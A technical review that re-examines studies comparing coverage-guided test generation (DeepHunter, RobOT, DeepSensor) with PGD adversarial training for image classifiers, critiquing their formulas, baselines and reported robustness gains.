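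For coverage retraining, Yan and colleagues mixed generated adversarial examples into the original training data, in the proportions used in earlier testing papers. They took their PGD training settings from Mądry and colleagues. The coverage-guided test images came from DeepHunter. The source of the retraining images is less clear, because Yan and colleagues name DeepXplore and the surprise adequacy method when describing the design, but attribute a failed retraining run to DeepHunter's images when discussing the results.

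### Results of the cross-test

The table shows the share of images that three of the networks classified correctly. The figures for the original networks were calculated from the changes that Yan and colleagues list beside each result.

| Network | Training | Ordinary images | Coverage-guided tests | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 (MNIST) | Original | 98.6% | 87.9% | 0% |
| | Coverage retraining | 98.7% | 90.3% | 0% |
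| | PGD training | 97.6% | 91.3% | 19.2% |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | Original | 91.8% | 59.1% | 0% |
| | Coverage retraining | 75.4% | 60.5% | 0.13% |
| | PGD training | 86.7% | 57.5% | 36.6% |
| SADL-1 (SVHN) | Original | 89.7% | 76.05% | 0% |
| | Coverage retraining | 93.97% | 82.95% | 0% |
| | PGD training | 85.8% | 71.25% | 46.6% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that each method protects a network only against its own kind of input. If so, that would give some support to the claim that testing complements adversarial training, since combining methods that repair different faults might repair both.

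There is strong evidence that coverage retraining gives no protection against PGD. Seven of the eight retrained networks classified between 0% and 1.1% of images correctly under the attack. VGG-16 got 9.99%, an apparent gain of 8.8 points, but its accuracy on ordinary images had fallen from 92.8% to 10%. A network that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label also scores 10%, and no attack can change its answers. Yan and colleagues attribute the drop to the very large alterations in DeepHunter's images, which kept the retraining from converging. ResNet-20 had a smaller drop of 16.4 points on ordinary images and gained 1.4 points on the coverage-guided tests.

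### Did PGD training hurt accuracy on coverage-guided tests?

The other half of the conclusion is shakier. PGD training raised accuracy on coverage-guided tests for all three MNIST networks, and LeNet-1 did better on them after PGD training than after coverage retraining. Accuracy fell for the other five networks. But PGD training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images (Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network went from 95.2% to 87.3%), and a network that is worse at recognising house numbers will be worse at recognising rotated house numbers too. The useful comparison is therefore between the two losses:

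| Network | Change on ordinary images (points) | Change on coverage-guided tests (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | −1.07 | +3.4 |
| LeNet-4 | −1.72 | +1.1 |
| LeNet-5 | −1.97 | +0.2 |
| VGG-16 | −5.0 | −1.4 |
| ResNet-20 | −5.04 | −1.7 |
| SADL-1 | −3.9 | −4.8 |
| SADL-2 | −6.12 | −4.8 |
| SADL-3 | −4.87 | −5.23 |

PGD training reduced accuracy more on DeepHunter's coverage-guided tests (right-hand column) than on ordinary images only for SADL-1 and SADL-3, and the difference was less than a point each time. For the two CIFAR-10 networks, the loss on coverage-guided tests was about a third of the loss on ordinary images. So PGD training helped little on these tests, but most of the harm looks like its usual reduction in accuracy rather than particular damage to how the networks handle DeepHunter's alterations.

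The same correction shrinks the benefit of coverage retraining. SADL-1 gained 6.9 points on coverage-guided tests but also 4.27 on ordinary images, which suggests that the original network was undertrained. Yan and colleagues did not fine-tune a copy of the network on the original data for the same length of time, so it is unclear how much of the 6.9-point gain came from the tests rather than extra training.

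Another problem with the MNIST rows is that adversarial training did not work on the three LeNets. After PGD training, they got only 19.2%, 9.6% and 30.5% right under PGD, against roughly 90% for the network of Mądry and colleagues at the same ε. Network size is probably part of the reason. LeNet-1 has 3,246 weights and LeNet-5 has 44,426, whereas the layers that Mądry and colleagues describe for their MNIST network contain more than three million. They found that PGD training needs a much larger network than ordinary training does, and that their smallest networks ended up giving the same answer for every input. Size can't be the whole explanation, since LeNet-4 did worse than the smaller LeNet-1. Whatever the cause, the LeNets' scores on coverage-guided tests are little evidence about networks on which adversarial training worked. The CIFAR-10 networks are a fairer sample, since they reached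 36.6% and 40.9%, not very far below the 45.8% of Mądry and colleagues' much wider network.

The two attacks in the cross-test also differed greatly in strength. PGD reduced most of the original networks to zero accuracy, while the same networks still classified between 57% and 90% of the coverage-guided tests correctly. This seems inconsistent with another result in the paper, where DeepHunter's images fooled LeNet-1 92.5% of the time. Yan and colleagues must have used a much milder test set in the cross-test than in that experiment. They also do not specify whether they reran DeepHunter on each retrained network. Stronger tests, or tests newly generated for each retrained network, might have shown a clearer difference between the two kinds of training, in either direction.

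### How DeepHunter and PGD compare as generators

Yan and colleagues also generated 1,000 images per network with each method and counted how many the network misclassified. Seven of the networks misclassified at least 99.8% of the PGD images. For DeepHunter's images, the rate ranged from 61.7% on SADL-1 to 94.4% on the CIFAR-10 networks, and it was higher than PGD's only on VGG-16 (94.4% versus 88.7%).

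PGD managed this with far smaller changes. The table shows the largest change to any pixel, averaged over the images.

| Dataset | DeepHunter | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.96 to 0.99 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.11 to 3.24 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.68 to 0.71 | 0.031 |

DeepHunter's distances on CIFAR-10 exceed 1, but no pixel can change by more than 1 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The distances must be on another scale, perhaps because the images were standardised first, so the hundredfold difference between the two methods on this dataset is probably an artefact.

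Yan and colleagues warn that this distance is not an ideal measure, because it treats rotations and shifts unfairly. If a white stroke on a black background moves one pixel to the right, the pixels along its edges flip between 0 and 1, the largest change possible, yet anyone would still read the same digit. DeepHunter's limit on pixel changes takes this into account, but Yan and colleagues compared the finished image with the original. Their distances therefore show that DeepHunter's images lie well outside PGD's perturbation set, but not that the images are worse tests.

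Yan and colleagues also altered the gradient attack to limit any change in coverage while it searched for failures. It still succeeded almost 100% of the time on every network, so an attack can find plenty of failures without exercising new parts of the network.

### Adding coverage-raising examples step by step

If coverage identifies useful training examples, a network should become more robust as its training set covers more of its behaviour. To test this, Yan and colleagues generated a large pool of adversarial examples and picked the 250 that raised coverage most. They added these to the training data and repeated the step until they had added 2,500. They trained a version of the network on each of the eleven resulting training sets, including the original. They attacked every version and calculated eleven measures, including the misclassification rate, the network's confidence in its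 wrong answers, and how often adversarial examples still worked after blurring.

Coverage rose along the sequence, but none of the eleven measures improved steadily. That alone is weak evidence, because retraining is noisy and 250 images are a small addition to MNIST's 60,000, so the curves would probably have been jagged even if coverage helped a little. The correlations are more informative. Across all networks and datasets, Kendall's τ between a coverage criterion and a robustness measure never went beyond about 0.4 in either direction, and most values were much closer to 0. Dong and colleagues had found similarly weak correlations in their 100 models. The coarser criteria also could not rise much. With a threshold of 0.1 or 0.3, the original training data already activated every neuron of LeNet-1.

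The design lacked a comparison with adversarial examples that leave coverage unchanged. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) added one when they replicated the study in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*. They ran DeepHunter in a loop, so that each round of tests targeted the latest version of the network. They retrained either on failing images that raised coverage or on failing images that did not. The two groups of networks did not differ significantly on any of the eleven measures. The p-values ranged from 0.079 to 0.487, so they could have missed a small effect, but there was no sign of a large one. *FuzzInsight* (2026) similarly reports substantial gains from retraining on fuzzed images, with only modest differences between the criteria that guided the fuzzer.

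### The replication with pixel changes only

Yang and colleagues also repeated the comparison with PGD training, adding a larger network (ResNet-56), a dataset of satellite images, and FGSM attacks. As in the original study, the gradient attacks fooled networks significantly more often than DeepHunter did, and training on gradient attacks significantly lowered accuracy on DeepHunter's tests (p = 0.024). But they too compared raw accuracies, and retrained networks had lost accuracy on ordinary images (p = 0.002), so the drop on DeepHunter's tests may again be mostly that general loss.

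Yan and colleagues had suggested that training on one method's images fails to protect against the other's because the two methods alter images in different ways. Yang and colleagues tested this with two versions of DeepHunter, one that could only change pixel values and one that could only move pixels or blur the image. If Yan and colleagues' explanation were right, PGD training should have helped more against the version that, like PGD, changes pixel values. It did not, and Yang and colleagues infer that the two methods find different defects "even using the same image transformations".

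This inference doesn't account for the size of the changes. According to Yan and colleagues, DeepHunter's default limit lets every pixel change by up to 51 brightness levels out of 255. Yang and colleagues' PGD training allowed 16 levels on CIFAR-10 and 8 on SVHN. Brightening a photograph by 40 levels is a pixel change, but it is far larger than any the network saw in PGD training. The simplest explanation for both studies' results is that DeepHunter's tests mostly fall outside PGD's perturbation set, where PGD training isn't meant to provide robustness. A clean test of Yang and colleagues' idea would limit DeepHunter to the same ε as PGD.

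### An independent check with rotations and shifts

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) studied rotations and shifts, the alterations that most clearly distinguish DeepHunter from PGD. They rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to three pixels, without using a coverage criterion, and compared ordinary networks with properly PGD-trained ones.

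| Network | Ordinary images | Random rotation and shift | Worst rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, PGD training | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |

The last column comes from trying 775 combinations of angle and shift on each image. The CIFAR-10 results match Yan and colleagues' pattern, with a small drop in accuracy on altered images and a larger one on ordinary images. On MNIST, PGD training lowered accuracy on randomly altered digits by six points but hardly changed accuracy on ordinary digits. Shifts caused nearly all of the drop. Yan and colleagues' LeNets showed the opposite effect, which is another reason not to rely on those three networks. DeepHunter's mixture of blur, noise and contrast changes may also account for some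 of the difference.

Engstrom and colleagues then added random rotations and shifts to training, which raised the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 60.9% to 90.9% on random alterations and from 2.8% to 58.9% on the worst ones. When they tried ten random alterations of each image at every training step and trained on the one with the highest loss, accuracy on the worst alterations reached 69.2%. This second method is adversarial training with rotations and shifts in the perturbation set. It provided the protection that PGD training lacked, without a fuzzer or coverage criterion, and its gain was far larger than the 1.4 points that ResNet-20 got from coverage retraining on a different mix of alterations.

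One of their findings supports testers' use of random search. Gradient attacks work poorly for rotations because the loss rises and falls many times as the angle changes, so the attack gets stuck on a low peak. Against the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 200 gradient steps left accuracy at 62.7%, while the worst of ten random tries lowered it to 20.1%. DeepHunter's random alterations are a sensible choice for this kind of change, though they are a poor substitute for PGD inside a small ε.

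### The combination that neither study tried

Neither Yan and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues applied both coverage-based retraining and adversarial training to the same network, so their studies don't show what happens when a PGD-trained network is then retrained on coverage-guided tests. Engstrom and colleagues give some reason for optimism about combining the two. They found that pixel attacks and rotations reduce accuracy roughly additively when combined, as one would expect if they exploit separate weaknesses. But robustness to one can still conflict with robustness to the other. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves for a simple classification task that a model gains robustness to small pixel changes by relying on a feature that a rotation or shift can hide, and gains robustness to rotations by ignoring that feature.

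SADL-1 would be a good model for testing whether training on both PGD examples and coverage-guided tests helps. After PGD training, its accuracy was 46.6% under PGD and 71.25% on coverage-guided tests, compared with 82.95% on coverage-guided tests for the copy retrained on such tests. Further training the PGD-trained model on both kinds of input might raise its accuracy on coverage-guided tests without reducing its accuracy under PGD, or it might raise one and lower the other.

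## RobOT: choosing tests by their loss

RobOT uses the loss instead of coverage to guide testing. Wang, Chen and colleagues switched partly because studies such as Dong and colleagues' had found little connection between neuron coverage and robustness. They also point out that earlier researchers had mostly judged retrained networks by ordinary accuracy, so few had rigorously checked whether the tests improved robustness. A test is useful only if retraining on it makes the network more robust, so a good measure of a test should predict that improvement.

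Wang, Chen and colleagues look to adversarial training for such a measure. Adversarial training succeeds by training on the allowed changes with the highest loss, so they infer that tests with a high loss should also be the most valuable for retraining.

RobOT repeats the usual cycle of fuzzing and retraining until the network reaches the user's target accuracy on a validation set of adversarial examples or the testing budget runs out.

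### Zero-order and first-order loss

The zero-order loss of a test is simply its loss. For a test x^t made from a seed with correct label y,

$$\mathrm{ZOL}(x^t) = L(\theta, x^t, y).$$

Ranking tests by zero-order loss favors those made from seeds that already had a high loss. In the toy classifier with w = (1, 1) and ε = 0.1, if the loss is the negative of the score, the worst allowed change to the seed (0.5, 0.3) gives a loss of −0.6. The seed (0.1, 0.05) has a loss of −0.15 before any change. The ranking would put every test made from (0.1, 0.05), even those altered in the wrong direction, above every test made from (0.5, 0.3).

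First-order loss (FOL) corrects for this by measuring how close a test is to the highest loss around its own seed. It comes from research on adversarial training. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, wanted to know how well an attack such as PGD had solved the inner maximisation. They proposed

$$c(x^t) = \max_{x\in\mathcal{X}} \big\langle x - x^t,\; \nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big\rangle,$$

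where X is the set of allowed inputs around the seed x⁰. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. The formula estimates how much further the loss could rise if the attack moved from x^t to the best allowed point and the slope stayed the same. A value of zero means that no allowed move leads uphill. The name is confusing, because a *low* first-order loss indicates a *high* ordinary loss compared with other points near the seed.

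If the attacker may change each pixel by at most ε, the maximum has a simple form:

$$c(x^t) = \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1 - \langle x^t - x^0,\; \nabla_x L\rangle.$$

For a loss with a constant slope, the left-hand term is the whole climb available from the seed, and the right-hand term is the part that the attack has already climbed. On the toy classifier, the climb available is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and PGD uses it up in three steps:

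| Point | Score | Climb so far | First-order loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3), the seed | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| (0.46, 0.26) | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| (0.42, 0.22) | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| (0.4, 0.2), the worst point | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |

Wang, Ma and colleagues checked that the measure tracks the strength of real attacks. They ran ten-step PGD on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and sorted the resulting images into 20 groups by the measure. The network had lower accuracy and higher loss on groups with lower values, and the relationship was roughly linear.

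### The missing term in RobOT's formula

Many test generators limit the straight-line (L2) distance from the seed, instead of the change to each pixel. The allowed inputs then form a ball of radius ε around x⁰, and the same derivation gives

$$c(x^t) = \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_2 - \langle x^t - x^0,\; \nabla_x L\rangle.$$

Wang, Chen and colleagues give only ε‖∇L‖₂ for this case, without the right-hand term. Their proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which states that an inner product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths. They apply it to x − x^t, whose length they take to be at most ε. But ε limits the distance from the seed. A test at the edge of the ball may have no room to move further along the gradient, although it could move up to 2ε in the opposite direction. The shorter formula is correct at the seed, where the missing term is zero, but not in general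 for the tests made from it.

In the toy case with a ball of radius 0.1, the worst point is about (0.43, 0.23). The correct first-order loss falls from 0.14 at the seed to 0 there. RobOT's L2 formula gives 0.14 at both points, and at every other point too, because the slope never changes. It measures how steep the loss is and not whether the attack has converged. Wang, Ma and colleagues had warned that the size of the gradient is not a suitable criterion for a constrained problem like this one. (*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) likewise keeps the right-hand term.)

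With the usual cross-entropy loss, the error can even reverse the ranking. For two classes and a score s, this loss is log(1 + e⁻ˢ), which gets steeper as the score falls. From the seed to the worst point in the ball, RobOT's formula rises from 0.044 to 0.048, while the correct value falls from 0.044 to 0. RobOT's formula would therefore rate the strongest test as slightly weaker than the unaltered seed. The effect is harder to predict in real networks, because the slope of the loss also depends on how the network bends between the two points.

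It is hard to tell how much this affected RobOT's results, because Wang, Chen and colleagues also give the correct formula for pixel-wise limits, which suits FGSM and PGD, and do not specify which formula they used in each experiment. Wang, Wei and colleagues later added to the confusion by describing FOL as the distance between a test and its seed, which matches neither formula.

### Does a low first-order loss indicate a robust network?

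Wang, Chen and colleagues used small LeNet-5 networks for MNIST, SVHN (house numbers) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing pictures), and a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they compared the original network with copies retrained on 5% and 10% of a pool of generated tests. They attacked each network with FGSM and PGD and plotted the first-order loss (FOL) of the resulting examples. FOL values were closer to zero for networks retrained on more tests. They conclude that FOL is strongly correlated with robustness, and explain that a more robust network has a flatter loss.

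Three networks per dataset, differing only in the amount of retraining, are weak evidence for such a general conclusion. Wang, Ma and colleagues found that during adversarial training, their networks had lower values after 10 epochs than after 60 or 100, although the networks were presumably less robust at 10. In other comparisons, the finished networks with lower values were more robust. A low value mainly shows that the attack has converged, which can happen whether or not the network is robust.

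### Choosing tests across the range or at both ends

A fuzzer usually produces more tests than anyone wants to retrain on, so RobOT needs a rule for choosing among them. Wang, Chen and colleagues offer two:

- KM-ST, the k-multisection strategy, divides the range from the lowest to the highest first-order loss into k equal sections and picks the same number of tests at random from each.
- BE-ST, the bi-end strategy, sorts the tests by first-order loss and takes half of its selection from each end.

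Suppose ten tests have the values 0, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.07, 0.12 and 0.20, and the tester wants four. With k = 4, each section is 0.05 wide. KM-ST takes one of the seven tests below 0.05, along with those at 0.07, 0.12 and 0.20. BE-ST takes the tests at 0, 0.12 and 0.20 and one of the two at 0.01. A random choice would include about three tests below 0.05. Both rules therefore choose tests that are diverse in loss, but neither uses information about how the images were altered or which neurons they activate.

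The reason for including weak tests also comes from work on adversarial training. Wang, Ma and colleagues replaced PGD with the much weaker FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs, and the finished network was more robust. They then designed a training method that allows weak examples at the start and requires progressively lower first-order losses as training goes on. Adversarial training therefore used this measure to vary the strength of its examples two years before RobOT. BE-ST instead supplies weak and strong examples at the same time.

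To test the selection rules, Wang, Chen and colleagues built one pool of tests with FGSM and PGD, and one each with DeepXplore, DLFuzz and ADAPT. They retrained networks on 1% to 10% of each pool. They compared the FOL rules with DeepGini, which selects the tests the network is most uncertain about, measured by how evenly it spreads its probability over the labels. The FOL rules gave better results in all but one case. Averaged over each pool, their improvement in robustness was 30% to 85% larger than DeepGini's. Ordinary accuracy hardly changed when the tests came from attacks. The largest drop was from 88.8% to 87.1%, on SVHN.

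But they did not compare the rules with random selection. DeepGini is a doubtful substitute for it, since it is designed to find tests that a network will probably get wrong. Wang, Wei and colleagues point out that this doesn't help when every test in the pool has already failed. They included random selection when they tested their own selection method. Their method improved robustness by 11–18% more than random selection did, 12–18% more than KM-ST, 17–39% more than BE-ST and 40–45% more than DeepGini. KM-ST was therefore about as good as random selection, and BE-ST was worse.

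A difference in how the rule was implemented may explain the KM-ST result. RobOT divides the *range of values* into equal sections, whereas Wang, Wei and colleagues describe the rule as dividing the sorted tests into k equal *sublists*. In the example with ten tests, equal sublists would again take most of the selection from below 0.05. If they implemented the rule as they describe it, the selected tests would have nearly the same spread of values as a random sample, so similar results would be expected. But RobOT's own team reported something similar in *QuoTe*, the journal extension of RobOT (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022). Wang, Wei and colleagues quote them as finding that random selection "performs surprisingly well in some cases" and comes close to KM-ST.

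### The fuzzing loop

RobOT's fuzzer looks for tests at both ends of the FOL range, as BE-ST does. It steers the search with the objective

$$\mathrm{obj}(x') = \sum_{i=2}^{k} P(c_i) - P(c_1) + \lambda\,\mathrm{FOL}(x'),$$

where P(c₁) is the probability of the label that the network gave before the alteration, and the other terms are the probabilities of the next most likely labels. Wang, Chen and colleagues set k = 5 and λ = 1. For each seed, the fuzzer keeps a list of images that begins with the seed alone, and works through it as follows:

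1. It takes an image from the list and computes the gradient of the objective with respect to the pixels.
2. It moves the image along the gradient, multiplying the step by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5 so that repeated searches do not produce duplicates.
3. If the result is within the distance limit ε, and its first-order loss is either at least as high as any so far or below a tiny threshold, the fuzzer adds it to the list.
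4. If the network also gives this image a different label, the fuzzer saves it as a failing test.
5. After a few steps it goes on to the next image in the list, and when the list is empty it starts on the next seed.

The search favours tests with a higher first-order loss, which according to the paper are weaker adversarial examples. Strong examples have to qualify by having a loss below a threshold, which Wang, Chen and colleagues set at 10⁻¹⁸, or practically zero. With the shorter L2 formula and cross-entropy loss, every failing test of the toy classifier has a first-order loss above 0.07, so none could qualify that way. On a real network some might, but the fuzzer may still have collected mainly tests with a high first-order loss.

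As printed, the algorithm also measures each new test's distance from the image it took from the list, which may already be an altered version of the seed. Over several rounds, a test could therefore drift further than ε from the original. The released code may well handle this differently.

RobOT's loop is close to PGD, since both follow a gradient in small steps within a distance limit. RobOT also uses random step lengths and a different objective, and it saves intermediate images, so its tests vary in loss, but it makes the same kind of alteration as PGD. A 2025 doctoral thesis, *A Contextual Robustness-Oriented Testing Framework for Deep Learning Models*, criticises gradient-based fuzzers in general for perturbations that often come only from the gradients of individual seeds. Such tests cannot supply the rotations and blurs that PGD training leaves out.

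The small number of steps also leaves some seeds without failing tests. As Wang, Wei and colleagues (2023) explain in *Aster*, the fuzzer can hardly produce a failing test from a seed if the first-order loss settles before the label changes. This happens more often on networks whose training has smoothed out their responses. In the *Aster* experiments on networks trained with Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, RobOT and ADAPT found no failing tests from many of the seeds. Specially prepared replacement seeds gave RobOT 166% more tests on average and reduced the number of unsuccessful seeds by 31%. RobOT also produces far fewer tests on adversarially trained networks, which are the ones that matter for the claim that testing complements adversarial training.

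### Twenty minutes of fuzzing against ADAPT

Wang, Chen and colleagues compared their fuzzer with the coverage-guided ADAPT by running each for 5, 10 and 20 minutes and retraining a network on the tests it found. They measured the gain in accuracy on a validation set of FGSM and PGD examples. After 20 minutes the results were:

| Dataset | Tests, RobOT | Tests, ADAPT | Gain, RobOT (points) | Gain, ADAPT (points) |
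|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7,226 | 8,943 | 68.0 | 54.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 18,527 | 21,872 | 69.0 | 27.2 |
| SVHN | 24,864 | 33,692 | 40.0 | 34.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,050 | 6,947 | 27.4 | 20.5 |
| Average | 13,667 | 17,864 | 51.1 | 34.2 |

RobOT achieved a larger gain on every dataset with fewer tests, and also did so after 5 and 10 minutes. This is good evidence that choosing tests by their loss improves robustness to these attacks more than choosing them by coverage. Wang, Chen and colleagues explain that ADAPT tends to produce many tests around one seed to raise coverage, and that not all of them are useful for retraining.

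The average exaggerates the usual difference, though, because Fashion-MNIST accounts for most of it. Without that dataset, the average gap falls from 16.9 points to 8.6. The attack settings for Fashion-MNIST are also odd, possibly because of a misprint. FGSM could change each pixel by 0.03, but PGD's listed step size is one sixth of 0.3, ten times the equivalent setting for SVHN.

The number of tests mattered too. RobOT's average gain grew from 29.3 points after 5 minutes to 51.1 after 20, and ADAPT's grew from 16.0 to 34.2, so 20 minutes of ADAPT produced a larger gain than 5 minutes of RobOT. Neither gain had levelled off by then, so it's unclear how the two would compare if both ran until further tests stopped helping.

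The experiment compares RobOT only with ADAPT, not with plain PGD given the same 20 minutes and the same number of examples. RobOT's fuzzer works much like PGD, and PGD examples make up half of the validation set, so the comparison with ADAPT can't separate the benefit of choosing tests by first-order loss from the benefit of training on examples that resemble the validation set. A comparison with PGD would show whether choosing by first-order loss adds anything.

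### The drop on tests from other tools

RobOT comes closest to supporting its claim about diversity in an experiment with networks retrained on FGSM and PGD examples. Wang, Chen and colleagues evaluated these networks on tests from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and ADAPT. The table shows the share of tests the networks classified correctly, averaged over the three selection rules (BE-ST, KM-ST and DeepGini).

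| Dataset | DeepXplore | DLFuzz | ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 80.1% | 72.2% | 76.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 44.6% | 33.6% | 43.3% |
| SVHN | 34.6% | 31.0% | 24.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.4% | 13.9% | 17.6% |

On average, these results were lower than on attack examples by 18.64 points for DeepXplore, 26.41 for DLFuzz and 23.09 for ADAPT. The drops imply that the same networks got about 64% of the attack examples right. Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that retraining needs more diverse examples than attacks alone provide. They reason that if FGSM and PGD had covered everything the other tools could find, a network that had learned to resist those attacks should have done about as well on the tools' tests.

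The drop shows that robustness to one set of examples does not fully carry over to another. But the three testing tools may also have altered images more strongly than PGD did. Wang, Chen and colleagues list the attacks' step sizes, but for the tools they list only time limits and an activation threshold, with no limit on the size of the alterations. DeepXplore's original version has no such limit. Stronger alterations would lower accuracy even if the tools' tests were no more varied than PGD's. In that case, PGD training at a larger ε might have closed the gap without a testing tool.

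A drop in accuracy also doesn't show that training on the missing kind of test would help. Showing that would require comparing networks retrained with and without the tools' tests, on equal numbers of images, which Wang, Chen and colleagues did not do. When they retrained networks on a single source of examples, FGSM and PGD examples often improved robustness more than tests from any of the three tools on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. But the validation set also came from FGSM and PGD, so this comparison favoured the attacks, as did the one behind the drop.

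### Fixed attack examples are not adversarial training

These comparisons all start from ordinarily trained networks. Wang, Chen and colleagues generated a pool of FGSM and PGD examples in advance, selected up to 10% of it and trained the network for 10 more epochs, or 40 for CIFAR-10. They did not include a network trained with min-max adversarial training. The drops of 18.64 to 26.41 points are therefore evidence about retraining on a fixed set of examples. A network with full PGD training might have a smaller drop, or a similar one if the tools' tests lie far outside the set of perturbations it was trained against.

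The validation set is another reason for doubt. Wang, Chen and colleagues define robustness as accuracy on examples made by attacking the network being tested. But they describe only one validation set per dataset, with 10,000 examples from FGSM and 10,000 from PGD, which Wang, Wei and colleagues take to have been made by attacking the original network. If so, the retrained networks were tested on old examples, which Mądry and colleagues' results showed can be much easier to classify than new ones. Wang, Chen and colleagues did attack each retrained network when they studied the correlation between FOL and robustness, but for those attacks they reported only FOL, not accuracy.

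The attacks on CIFAR-10 were also mild. FGSM could change each pixel by up to 0.01, about a third of the 0.031 that Yan and colleagues allowed. Even so, RobOT's largest gain on CIFAR-10 was 27.4 points, less than its largest gain on each of the other three datasets. The biggest gains were on digits and clothing, where small networks and simple images make robustness easier to achieve.

None of this undermines RobOT's narrower finding that its tests are better for retraining than ADAPT's, but it means the experiments cannot show whether testing adds anything to adversarial training.

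### What QuoTe changed

Chen and colleagues turned RobOT into a more general framework for "quality-oriented testing". They added fairness as a second property that testing and retraining can improve. A model typically fails a fairness test when changing only a protected attribute, such as a person's sex, changes its decision about that person. They also extended the experiments from images to tabular data and to a wider variety of network designs. RobOT's code release points to two fairness test generators, AEQUITAS and ADF, as well as DeepXplore, DLFuzz and ADAPT.

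QuoTe kept the central idea of using a loss-based measure to choose or generate tests and then retraining the network on them. Wang, Wei and colleagues report that, in its experiments, FOL was again a better guide for improving robustness than existing techniques. Random selection also worked well in some of those experiments, which suggests that much of the benefit came from having enough failing tests and less from the rule for choosing them.

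QuoTe and RobOT also limit how much ordinary accuracy a network may lose. Wang, Wei and colleagues describe doing this either by keeping the drop in accuracy within one percentage point or by fuzzing for only 5 to 20 minutes. In one of QuoTe's experiments, this produced 4,023 tests for a CIFAR-10 network with 50,000 training images. Such a limit makes sense for a team that wants to repair a finished model without changing its everyday behaviour much. Min-max training usually lowers accuracy by more than this limit allows, but it protects much better against new attacks.

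## DeepSensor and context-aware fuzzing

RobOT's experiments did not include a comparison with min-max adversarial training. In *DeepSensor*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2022) compared their testing tool directly with what they call PGD-based adversarial training. They report that networks retrained on their tests were at least as robust as the PGD-trained ones in every case, and more robust against two attacks, DeepFool and JSMA. This would strongly support diverse tests if it held for full adversarial training, but that depends on what they counted as adversarial training.

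### How DeepSensor finds excitable neurons

Neuron coverage gives every neuron the same weight, but Jin and colleagues want tests that disturb the neurons responsible for a network's mistakes. In the original version of their paper, they looked for neurons whose output changes a lot when the input changes a little. In a revised version, *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors*, they look for "excitable" neurons, which contribute most to the change in the network's loss.

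To measure a neuron's contribution, the tool uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint effect among those who produced it. Let v(S) be the rise in loss when only the neurons in S respond to an alteration. Neuron n's Shapley value is the rise it adds on joining, averaged over every order π in which the neurons could join:

$$\phi_n=\frac{1}{|N|!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(P_n^{\pi}\cup\{n\})-v(P_n^{\pi})\big].$$

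Here N is the set of all neurons and P contains those that joined before n. Suppose an alteration raises the loss by 0.1 if only neuron A responds, by 0.5 if only B does, and by 1.0 if both do. A adds 0.1 when it joins first and 0.5 when it joins second, so its value is 0.3. B adds 0.5 or 0.9, so its value is 0.7. With Jin and colleagues' threshold of 0.5, only B counts as excitable. (Even LeNet-1, with 52 neurons, has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, so the tool must approximate this average.)

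DeepSensor then searches for an altered image that makes as many neurons excitable as possible. It uses particle swarm optimisation, which needs no gradients. The swarm contains 100 altered versions of the seed. Each version x moves by a velocity v, which the tool updates at every step:

$$v \leftarrow \omega v + 2r_1(p-x) + 2r_2(g-x).$$

The first term, weighted by ω, keeps the version moving in its current direction. The other two pull it towards p, the best image that version has found, and g, the best image any version has found. The random numbers r₁ and r₂ vary the strength of each pull. In one example, the search turned a photograph of a car into an image that VGG-16 classified as an airplane, with 37% of the network's neurons excitable.

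DeepSensor's tests do cause a wider variety of misclassifications than DeepHunter's. On the digit classifier LeNet-5, the two tools found almost the same number of failures from 1,000 seeds (18,349 for DeepSensor and 18,323 for DeepHunter), but DeepSensor's failures averaged 2.9 different wrong labels per seed, compared with 2.5 for DeepHunter's. On ResNet-20, trained on CIFAR-10, the averages were 2.0 and 1.5.

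Jin and colleagues compared the ten most excitable neurons under DeepSensor's tests with the top ten under each of PGD, JSMA and DeepFool, to show that DeepSensor's tests involve a wide variety of neurons. They write that DeepSensor's ten include almost all of the attacks' top neurons, and that the three attacks excite largely different neurons. These claims can't both be quite right, because ten neurons can include nearly all of three other sets of ten only if those sets largely overlap.

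### Retraining on 500 tests or 500 PGD examples

For the retraining comparison, Jin and colleagues trained each network for 20 epochs on 500 ordinary images and 500 tests made from them. In the PGD arm, they used 500 ordinary images and 500 PGD examples, also for 20 epochs. The networks were three LeNets for MNIST, ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for CIFAR-10, and MobileNet and ResNet-50 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

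They then attacked the retrained networks and calculated how much the attacks' success rate had dropped. The results, which they present as bar charts, follow this pattern:

| Comparison | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Against FGSM and PGD, compared with PGD retraining | DeepSensor no worse |
| Against DeepFool and JSMA, compared with PGD retraining | DeepSensor better |
| Against PGD, compared with DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepHunter | DeepSensor best on every model, with about 1.6 times the drop on average |
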